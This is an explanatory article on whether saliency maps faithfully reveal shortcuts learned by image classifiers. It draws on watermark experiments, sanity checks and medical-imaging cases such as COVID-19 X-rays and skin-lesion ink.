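| Training pictures | Class-linked test pictures | Balanced test pictures | Test pictures without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked watermark | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
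| Balanced watermark | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermark | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks in the top row lost 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the class, so they had learned the shortcut. Those trained on balanced watermarks did about equally well in every test condition.

Clark and colleagues then made maps of every test photograph with and without the watermark, using five methods: integrated gradients, gradient SHAP, two rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), and deconvolution. Gradient SHAP is closely related to integrated gradients and averages over random samples. LRP starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. Deconvolution also works backwards through the network but drops negative signals at each ReLU.

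They scored each map by its relative importance on the watermark:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|}$$

Here $|a_i|$ is the size of pixel $i$'s attribution, ignoring its sign, $W$ is the set of 1,983 watermark pixels, and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture. A value of 2 means that a watermark pixel gets twice the importance of an average pixel. If maps followed what the networks had learned, the value should be high for the class-linked networks and much lower for the others. These are the averages for watermarked cats:

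| Attribution method | Trained on class-linked watermark | Trained on balanced watermark | Trained without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

With every method, the watermark area scored highest for the networks trained without watermarks, which could not have learned the watermark as a shortcut. On the same photographs without the watermark, the area scored between about 1.0 and 1.2 for every kind of network.

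Across all three kinds of network, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been class-linked or balanced in training explained only 2% or 3%. A simple edge filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no network, gave watermarked cats an average RIW of 1.79, almost exactly the same as LRP gave for the balanced networks.

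The 2% or 3% figure understates the effect of training because the total variation includes the large gap between pictures with and without a watermark. Adding the watermark to a cat picture raised the LRP-αβ value by 1.10 in the class-linked networks and by 0.79 in the balanced ones, about 40% more in the class-linked networks. For integrated gradients, the increases were 0.78 and 0.69. So the maps do carry a trace of the shortcut, but the animal rescue charity can't see it because it doesn't have a comparison network trained on balanced data.

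### Why bright pixels get more credit

Clark and colleagues next reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and networks trained on them still relied on the watermark. Their AUROC was 92.2%, but fell to 78.2% on balanced pictures. However, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for the class-linked and balanced networks.

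The likely cause is that these methods multiply by the pixel value. Suppose a pale watermark pixel has the value 0.9 and the score's slope there is $g$, so its attribution is $0.9g$. With the colours reversed, the pixel's value is 0.1 and the slope is $-g$. The size of the attribution falls ninefold to $0.1|g|$, even though the network treats the picture the same way. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero contains the same factor. LRP-ε also contains it in simple ReLU networks, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), citing earlier work.

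Clark and colleagues got a similar result with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, storing hue, lightness and saturation as separate numbers. In the class-linked version, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. The networks learned this shortcut too, and their AUROC fell from 96.8% to 64.3% when lightness no longer predicted the class. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in both brightened and darkened pictures, but only for networks that had learned to use lightness, as a faithful map should.

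Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mainly on how salient a feature is in the test image, and that raw brightness matters more than edges. I think the evidence for the brightness claim is strong for methods that multiply by pixel values. A different baseline might help with a pale watermark, but it would create the same problem for features that match the new baseline.

### Features that help without predicting the class

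A balanced watermark can still be useful to a network, because using the fur underneath it requires separating the fur's brightness from the watermark's. A feature that doesn't predict the class on its own but helps a model use other features is called a suppressor.

For example, let $y$ be $+1$ for a dog and $-1$ for a cat, and let $n$ be random glare that is unrelated to the animal. One pixel on the animal records $x_1 = y + 2n$, and one pixel on the wall behind it records only the glare, $x_2 = n$. The best classifier subtracts the glare:

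$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - 2x_2 = y$$

The model is always right, although no one could tell a dog from a cat using the wall pixel alone. The gradient is $(1, -2)$, so a saliency map shows the wall as twice as important as the animal.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a two-feature model of this kind and finds that several popular methods give the suppressor a non-zero score, while a few others give it exactly zero. PATTERN, one of the methods that give it zero, scores a feature by how closely it varies with the model's output. Here the output is $y$, which is unrelated to the glare, so the wall pixel scores zero.

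Which score is right depends on whether the map is meant to show what the classifier uses or what predicts the target in the training data. If someone covers the wall pixel, the classifier is left with $y + 2n$ and will make mistakes whenever the glare is strong. The classifier therefore uses the wall, and a map that marks it is faithful. But it would be wrong to conclude from a bright wall on the map that walls predict dogs in the training data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that a method for finding confounding features must first be able to identify which features are statistically associated with the target. Clark and colleagues take the same view.

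If that requirement applies to one feature at a time, it can rule out features that are informative only in combination. Suppose a picture shows a dog whenever exactly one of two marks is present. Neither mark alone predicts whether there is a dog, but the two together determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026), which treats suppression as a problem of causal structure, acknowledges that interactions can create information that no single feature contains.

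Clark and colleagues point out that a network that uses a watermark only to subtract it doesn't need correcting, and that correcting it could make it less accurate. The charity could tell a suppressor from a shortcut without a saliency map by counting how often the breeder's logo appears on training images of dogs and of other animals.

Suppression doesn't explain the watermark results, though. If it did, the maps would give watermarks more importance in networks trained on balanced watermarks than in networks trained without them, but the experiment showed the reverse.

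### Whether the maps were wrong

A defender of the maps could say that they should show whatever affects the model's output, whether or not it is associated with the label. The accuracy figures give this some support. Networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8% on clean pictures but 84.7% when most of the dog pictures and few of the cat pictures had a watermark. The unfamiliar watermark apparently made these networks more likely to classify some dogs as cats, although the size of the drop varied between networks. A map that highlighted the watermark may therefore have been faithful, even though the networks had learned nothing about watermarks.

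This defence is weaker for the reversed colours, since changing how a file stores brightness shouldn't make an important feature unimportant. To find out how much of the importance was deserved, one could measure how much the watermark changed each network's score on each photograph and compare that with the map.

Ignoring the sign of the attributions may also have hidden a difference between the networks. In a network that has learned "watermark means dog", most of the watermark's pixels should push towards "dog". In a balanced network, some may push towards "dog" and others away from it. Four pixels with attributions of 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same average size as four with 2, −2, 2 and −2, but the signed averages are 2 and 0.

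The closest thing to contrary evidence comes from an experiment that predates Clark's and kept the signs of the attribution scores. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, put watermarks in random corners of zebra pictures and trained networks to separate zebras from horses. They varied the share of zebra pictures with watermarks. They divided each test picture into twelve named parts, such as eyes, mane and watermark, and averaged the signed LRP scores within each part. They dropped the signs only after averaging, then ranked the parts.

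The maps revealed the shortcut at a lower share of marked zebras than the accuracy figures did. The watermark stood out clearly in the maps once about 15% of the zebras were marked. At 25%, its average rank was about 2.3, but accuracy on marked and clean test pictures still differed by only 3.6%. At the highest shares, the rank approached 1.5 and the difference in accuracy reached 50%, because the network called every marked picture a zebra and every clean one a horse.

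This result is encouraging, but it doesn't refute Clark and colleagues. The watermark never appeared on horses, so no network was trained on uninformative watermarks. A network that had seen more marked zebras had both a stronger clue and more training in detecting the mark. The method's list of parts also included "watermark" from the start. Combining the two designs, with signed averages and a balanced training set, would show which difference matters.

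Clark and colleagues used one type of network and each method's default settings. They justify the defaults by arguing that users in practice have no known answer to tune against, which seems fair. A larger gap is that they didn't test plain gradients or Grad-CAM, the two methods that had done best in an earlier and better-known test of whether maps depend on the model.

### Scrambling what the network learned

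Adebayo and colleagues designed that test, which has two parts. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network hasn't learned what makes a 3 look different from an 8. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, they can't be showing what the properly trained network learned.

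The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both the random-weights test and the shuffled-labels test. Those from guided backpropagation, which zeroes negative gradients at each ReLU, barely changed as the weights became random. For a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still produced a plausible-looking map that highlighted most of the digit.

With integrated gradients, a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. When the ranking included the sign, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The shape of the bird survived because the method multiplies the gradients by the image. The difference between the two rankings gives some support to the objection that Clark's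 unsigned scores hide differences between networks. However, many published maps also leave out the sign, so their readers would miss the same differences.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures distorts these checks. For example, a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a random network may respond to it, as a trained network should. Similar maps from the two networks are then correct and do not show a fault in the method.

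In causal terms, the task influences both the trained network and the pictures used for testing, so it confounds the comparison. Their remedy is to average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map of picture $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The last factor is the probability that the picture comes from task $t$. The original check is the special case with only one ordinary task.

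Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, each picture showed an object from one group, such as an espresso, beside an object from a second group, such as a baboon, and the label depended only on the first object. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

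They show example maps rather than scores, but a few clear examples are enough to disprove the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The examples don't show that the method is safe to use on ordinary photographs, where the original finding still holds. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise describes passing the check as necessary but not sufficient.

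The outcome also depends on how researchers scramble the weights, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). That paper found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified is sensitive to the weights. Some newer methods still do badly. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, barely changed after researchers randomized the last three layers of a VGG16 network, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

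Scrambling destroys everything a network has learned, but the charity wants to detect one shortcut in a network that otherwise works. A method could easily pass the scrambling test and still fail to distinguish two good classifiers when only one uses the logo. Clark's design is much closer to the charity's problem.

### When only half of the cats are marked

*Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a 2022 interactive demonstration from Google's PAIR research group, applies plain gradients to a similar problem. The researchers trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. None of the cat images had a watermark in one training set, half did in another, and all did in the third. The researchers squared the gradients, kept the brightest 0.5% of pixels in each map and counted how many fell inside a rectangle around the watermark.

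For the network that had seen only watermarked cats, most of the brightest pixels fell inside the rectangle. This was largely true even for pictures without a watermark, though some maps missed the area entirely. The maps therefore helped explain the network's mistakes. The shortcut was stronger than Clark's because the watermark always indicated a cat, and squared gradients aren't multiplied by the pixel value. But this demonstration also lacks a balanced network.

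For the network trained with watermarks on half of its cat images, the map usually highlighted the watermark when the network mistook a watermarked dog for a cat. Very few maps highlighted the empty corner when it mistook an unmarked cat for a dog. Google PAIR concludes that saliency maps are not very good at showing what is missing. A gradient measures the effect of tiny pixel changes, which are far too small to produce a watermark in a blank corner.

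Google PAIR mentions another possible explanation. A network that has learned both cats and watermarks may misjudge an unmarked cat because it learned cats badly, and the corner may have played no part. The case matters to the charity under either explanation, because none of the public's photographs will carry the breeder's logo. Maps of the dogs that its classifier misses could easily fail to show why it missed them. The charity would do better to look at maps of the breeder's own pictures, or to paste the logo onto other animals and see whether the classifier's answer changes.

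The size of the covered region also mattered. With a coarse grid of black boxes, covering the corner changed the watermark network's prediction from "cat" to "dog", and the corner stood out on the map. With a finer grid it no longer stood out, because each box hid only part of the watermark and the rest was enough to keep the prediction at "cat". This is the saturation problem again, and it makes larger regions better at revealing a compact shortcut.

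Neither pixel-based nor region-based maps help when the shortcut has no specific location in the image. Another of the networks relied on the animal's colour, but its maps highlighted the face and body, as one would hope to see from a sound classifier. Google PAIR warns that such maps may do more harm than good.

### Better-looking maps and better models

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found evidence against their starting assumption that training a model to produce better saliency maps should improve the model. This would follow if a map that highlights the wrong region indicated a bad model.

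In the first experiment, a network had to tell whether a picture contained one or two small crosses. Every training picture also had a box in a bottom corner, on the right if there were two crosses and on the left if there was one. In the test pictures, the corners were swapped. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got the test pictures completely wrong, with an AUROC of 0.

They then tried several ways of directing a network to the crosses, using masks that marked their locations. Two penalise large gradients outside the mask. Another, ActDiff, shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any resulting change in the network's internal representation of the picture. The simplest method trains the network on only the shuffled pictures, so no training picture contains an intact box.

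All of these methods stopped the networks from relying on the box, and on these artificial pictures, better maps generally went with better test results. The exception was the network trained only on shuffled pictures, which classified the test pictures well even though its integrated-gradients map still gave importance to the box. Someone who judged this network by its map would have rejected a sound model. Clark and colleagues later found the same pattern in networks that had never seen a watermark.

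Viviano and colleagues then used medical images in which disease was correlated with the hospital or the angle of the X-ray. They reversed or altered that correlation in the test set and measured how well each map's brightest pixels overlapped with the region an expert had marked. The training methods improved accuracy on the altered test set, but better accuracy did not correspond strongly to better overlap.

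These experiments suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. For example, a hospital's scanner might make every image slightly brighter all over, and a network could pick up that brightness from the lungs alone. Its map would highlight the lungs, as expected, but the network would still fail on images from other hospitals. So if the charity retrains its classifier and the maps move from the logo to the dogs, that is a welcome change, but it doesn't replace a test on photographs from the public.

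### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Vision transformers instead divide the picture into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information across them. Newer versions restrict or simplify attention to save computing time.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers, using the same 1,000 photographs. It ranked the methods by their scores in the pointing game, with a box around the object as the target. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.17 between the convolutional ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a simplified form of attention.

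Grad-CAM changed the most. Its highest point fell inside the box for 98% of the photographs with ResNet-50 and 55% with EfficientViT-B2, while a random point would fall inside about 61% of the time. EfficientViT's final feature grid was unusually flat, which Nishankar and colleagues think leads Grad-CAM to form a sharp peak in the wrong place.

Even the good scores overstate how well the method locates objects, because the boxes are large. On the transformer Swin-B, Grad-CAM hit the box every time, but only 51% of its total importance lay on the object itself. These figures measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, but they show that a method's reputation on convolutional networks is a poor guide to its behaviour on other designs.

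Scrambling checks on transformers have had mixed results. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) tested its own attention-based method and found that the maps degraded badly as the network's weights became random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a similarly large change for its own transformer, which was designed to be easier to interpret. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applied existing methods to two standard transformers. Most of those maps responded only weakly to the sanity checks, and Grad-CAM hardly responded at all.

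None of these experiments planted a shortcut in a transformer. They give reasons to doubt that a method's good results on convolutional networks will carry over to transformers, but they don't show whether Clark's result would.

### Image-text models

Models such as CLIP and SigLIP score how well a picture matches a piece of text, so a user can ask for a saliency map for any word. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026) asked for maps of objects that weren't in the picture. The maps often highlighted whatever prominent object was there, such as a dog when the word was "cat".

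They trace this to how the models represent words. Each word becomes a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, and related words point in similar directions. If $\theta$ is the angle between the arrows for "dog" and "cat", and the map depends linearly on the word's arrow, then

$$V_{\text{cat}} = \cos(\theta)\,V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\text{rest}}$$

where $V_{\text{rest}}$ comes from the part of "cat" that has nothing in common with "dog". Across all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the cosine averaged 0.59 and never fell below 0.09. For an average pair, the map for an absent object therefore contains more than half of the map for the object that is present.

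The size of the problem varied with the method. On CLIP, the LeGrad method's maps had an average overlap with the pictured object of 58.7% when the word named that object and 40.9% when it named something absent. On SigLIP, the CheferCAM method scored 37.7% and 36.7%, so its maps were nearly the same whichever word the user typed.

To fix this, Bilgiç and colleagues subtract from the word's vector everything it shares with a list of related words. On a measure of how well the maps separate present from absent objects, where 50% is chance, this raised the average across nine combinations of model and method from 70.7% to 75.5%. There is still a lot of overlap between the two cases.

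They call these maps hallucinations, but some may be faithful. If the model's vectors for "cat" and "dog" point in mostly the same direction, the pixels of a dog raise the score for "cat", and a map that highlights them is correct. The mistake would then be to read the map as showing where a cat is. Removing the shared part of the vectors makes the map easier to read, but the map then explains the score for an altered "cat" vector, not the score the model computed.

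## What maps revealed and missed in real models and datasets

Experimenters who plant a watermark know what a good map should show. Nobody knows this in advance for an ordinary model, so an investigator who sees a map highlight a corner of the image has to look for other evidence to interpret it.

### Horses with a source tag

The best-known discovery concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers for the dataset's 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of texture within fixed areas of the picture. The other was a neural network first trained on ImageNet. They were almost equally good at ranking horse pictures above the rest, with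 average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6%.

The neural network's LRP maps were brightest on the horse and rider. But on some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's LRP maps were brightest in the lower left corner, over a small copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected a shortcut and checked the photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and those pictures came from the same online collection of horse photographs.

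When the researchers removed the tag from the horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

Clark and colleagues found that maps highlight watermarks even for networks that never learned to use them, so the bright corner alone looks like weak evidence that the classifier used the watermark. The neural network's map is dark in that corner of the same photograph, which helps a little, but the two sets of maps were made with different LRP rules, which could explain some of the contrast. The edits are much stronger evidence because they don't depend on any map. An unfamiliar mark might disturb a classifier that had never learned it, but there is no obvious reason it would make the classifier label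 a car as a horse.

It is less clear how much of the 80.5% came from the tag. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have used other cues. Its maps suggest these included the hurdles at riding events. For boats, the maps highlighted the water and marked the boats themselves as evidence against the class. The classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land as "aeroplane".

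### Sorting maps into groups

Few people would look through thousands of maps to find a tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps automatically. It shrinks every map to a small grid, 20 × 20 cells in their main analysis, and links each map to the ones most like it. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that contains each map's number of links. The method then computes the eigenvalues of

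$$L = D - W$$

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. For example, four maps linked in two separate pairs give

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have a few stray links between them, which makes the smallest eigenvalues slightly larger than zero. Investigators then look for a sudden jump in the sequence. (In practice, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $L$.)

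The method found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags in upright photographs; and tags in wide photographs. Neither the raw photographs nor the neural network's maps formed separate groups like these.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected the neural network's maps for all 20 classes by eye and noticed nothing wrong. SpRAy then picked out a small group of aeroplane maps that were bright along the top and bottom edges. The network needed square pictures, so the software had padded wide photographs by copying their border pixels outwards. In aeroplane pictures this often produced smooth bands of blue.

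To check whether the network used these bands, they filled the gaps in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, but noise could disrupt a network for many reasons. The pictures without aeroplanes gave more informative results. Their aeroplane scores rose when the bands were plain sky-blue, and uniform bands had more effect at the top and bottom than at the sides, as expected if the network associated them with sky. Still, the network relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so this shortcut was minor.

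*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that SpRAy works only for biases that appear in similar places from picture to picture, and that a person must still decide whether an unusual group is a fault. The horse result hints at the first limitation, as the tag ended up in two groups when its position varied with the photograph's format. SpRAy would work well for a breeder's logo that is always in the bottom right corner.

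### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had reason to doubt these results before making any saliency maps, because the teams had typically taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

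DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. They trained networks as the earlier teams had. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. The gap persisted with simpler models, and also when only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.

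The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, and the patient's shoulders and diaphragm. On one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the two bottom corners. DeGrave and colleagues read these as signs that the sources differed in labelling and patient positioning.

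Their attribution method, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over many baselines $x'$ instead of using one:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of negative X-rays used in training. A white letter on a dark background differs a lot from most of those X-rays at the same pixels, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is large there whether or not the network has learned anything about letters. Like the horse maps, these maps alone therefore leave doubt about whether the network uses the letters.

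DeGrave and colleagues checked by editing X-rays. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with the effect of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images.

| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds | Random edits with a larger effect |
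|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | about 1,000,000 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | about 280 times lower | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | about 710 times higher | 4 of 1,000 |

These figures come from individual images, but the effects are very large. Another check used a generative network that redraws negative X-rays to resemble positive ones and vice versa. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the borders.

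Performance that survives at a new hospital may still depend on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues point out that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, and that differences in patients' positions carried over between their two datasets. A classifier could therefore use such cues everywhere. They conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance. This is an inference, because they measured the half of performance that was lost at new hospitals but not how much of the other half depends on shortcuts.

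Janizek said in a statement from the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that such a system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only over many. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a classifier by Bassi and Attux whose LRP maps matched the areas that radiologists considered important, but their experiments also found signs of bias in the database. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and shortcut learning was a major reason.

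### Ink on skin

Doctors often draw on the skin to show where to take a biopsy, and the ink appears in photographs used to train classifiers. The ink raises the same worry as the rulers Carter and colleagues mention, because doctors may mark the lesions that look most suspicious. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* recounts an earlier finding that a classifier rated harmless moles as more dangerous when they had markings beside them.

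In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) studied how a classifier used ink in 12,563 photographs with seven diagnostic labels. They used a separate network to find the ink, averaged each saliency map's scores over the inked pixels, and averaged the results across pictures with the same diagnosis. The ink received more importance in pictures of melanoma than in those of most other conditions, and they concluded that the classifier treated ink as evidence of melanoma.

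The classifier's mistakes support this reading. Ink seemed to help it recognise melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. As Pfau and colleagues included pictures with more importance on the ink, accuracy rose for these two conditions and fell for all the others. When they blanked out everything except the ink, the classifier made the same prediction as before for 52% of the pictures, a high share for pictures that no longer contain a lesion.

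Ink appeared in only 58% of the melanoma pictures, compared with 66% of all pictures and 74% of those showing basal cell carcinoma. Training gave the seven labels equal weight, so ink should have slightly lowered the probability of melanoma, from 14.3% to 12.9%. Pfau and colleagues suggest that the classifier may confuse ink with dark pigment. If so, ink would be a source of error but not a shortcut, because it doesn't predict melanoma in the training data.

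They also trained a classifier on a dataset where ink was equally common for every diagnosis. The importance of ink varied less between diagnoses (the variance fell from 0.007 to 0.003), but the difference was not statistically significant. When they blanked out everything except the ink, this classifier switched to "Other" for 79% of the pictures, a more sensible response. So balancing the ink probably helped, but the maps alone were not enough to show this.

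### Cues without a location

Some shortcuts, unlike tags, markers and ink, don't occupy a particular place in an image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* searched four collections of COVID-19 X-rays using networks called detectives, each designed to detect one kind of shortcut. If a detective can separate positive from negative images, the collection contains that shortcut. The networks detected differences in both sharpness and contrast between the two groups in COVIDx, an early public collection, but neither difference in the three collections that medical professionals had put together.

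A simpler cue of the same kind, overall brightness, shows what a saliency map would do with it. Suppose a classifier's score is just the average of all $N$ pixel values:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

The gradient is $1/N$ at every pixel, so the gradient map is a uniform grey. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel a score of $x_i/N$, so its map is a copy of the X-ray. The bones and heart, which are white in an X-ray, would be the brightest parts, and a doctor could easily conclude that the classifier relied on anatomy. Both maps are correct about this classifier, but few people would suspect from either one that it relies on brightness.

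Even when a cue has a specific location, a saliency map doesn't identify which property of that region affects the prediction. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compared a classifier for "big nose" with one for "pointy nose". Three attribution methods highlighted the nose for both, and the maps were too similar to distinguish the classifiers. Yet changes to a face that raised one classifier's score tended to lower the other's.

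### How well maps locate disease

Medical images make it possible to compare maps with experts' judgement. One large comparison used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to provide a reference, and three others outlined them independently to show how well people agree. The researchers then tested seven attribution methods on the same images. They measured the overlap between a map's highlighted region $A$ and the reference outline $B$ as

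$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. They also checked whether each map's highest point fell inside the outline.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. On average, its overlap was 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and the map's highest point fell inside the outline 29% less often. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76% lower. The maps did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. They did better than the radiologists on two conditions. For one of these, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the overlap was more than twice as high.

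The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is the hardest to interpret. The classifier detected them very well (AUROC 0.969), but the saliency maps' average overlap with the devices was only 0.163, and the maps' highest point fell on the device just 36% of the time.

One possible reason is that the maps are too coarse. For example, a tube 4 pixels wide and 200 pixels long covers 800 pixels. If Grad-CAM highlights a band 32 pixels wide along its whole length, the band covers 6,400 pixels and the overlap is $800/6400 = 0.125$. The map would score badly even though it followed the tube exactly. The map's highest point could also miss such a thin target by a few pixels.

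The classifier may instead use something else. Patients with tubes are often very ill and lying down, so their X-rays could differ in many other ways. A map that highlighted one of those differences would be faithful but still score badly. High overlap can also be misleading, since a method that tends to highlight the middle of the chest will often overlap a large heart regardless of what the classifier uses.

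An overlap score can't show whether the map is poor or the classifier is using an unexpected cue, but covering the outlined finding can help. If the classifier's confidence drops sharply, it was using the finding, and the map should have highlighted it. If the confidence stays high, the classifier has other evidence, which may be a shortcut or another sign of the same disease.

### Covering whole regions

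In *Mask of truth* (2024), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues took 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish collection PadChest and trained separate networks on whole images, on the lungs alone and on everything except the lungs. They cut the images along either the outline of the lungs or a rectangle around them.

Networks trained on images with the whole rectangle blacked out still detected all five conditions, with AUROCs of at least 0.74. A model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray's projection reached AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.77, depending on the condition. Networks trained on whole images also did better on every condition when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs were visible.

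A radiology resident with five years' experience looked at 75 of the X-rays. In images without lungs, he identified only 2 of 35 conditions. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are missing. The networks evidently used information in these images that he missed, but unlike him, they had trained on thousands of them.

This result is strong evidence that the X-rays contain predictive cues outside the lungs, but weaker evidence that a network trained on whole images depends on them. That network's representations of whole images had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to its representations of images without lungs, and only 0.76 to those of the lungs alone. The lower similarity may be because the lung cut-outs were less familiar to the network. Retraining avoids that problem, but a retrained network can use cues that the original ignored. It may also learn from the shape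 of the cut, as Rong and colleagues showed. Cutting out a rectangle reduces that risk.

Sourget and colleagues also made maps with SHAP, which divides the image into small regions and estimates each region's contribution by covering different combinations of them. For an enlarged heart, the maps highlighted the heart and, in some patients, a pacemaker, which makes sense because people with pacemakers often have heart disease. When the lungs were missing, the maps highlighted areas at the image's edges with no apparent medical or technical meaning. Sourget and colleagues warn that SHAP may miss cues such as the noise of a particular scanner.

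The second dataset, Chákṣu, contains 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by examining the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and comparing the size of the hollow in its centre with the size of the whole disc.

| Part visible in training and testing | AUROC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Optic disc only | 0.78 |
| Rectangle around the disc only | 0.64 |
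| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

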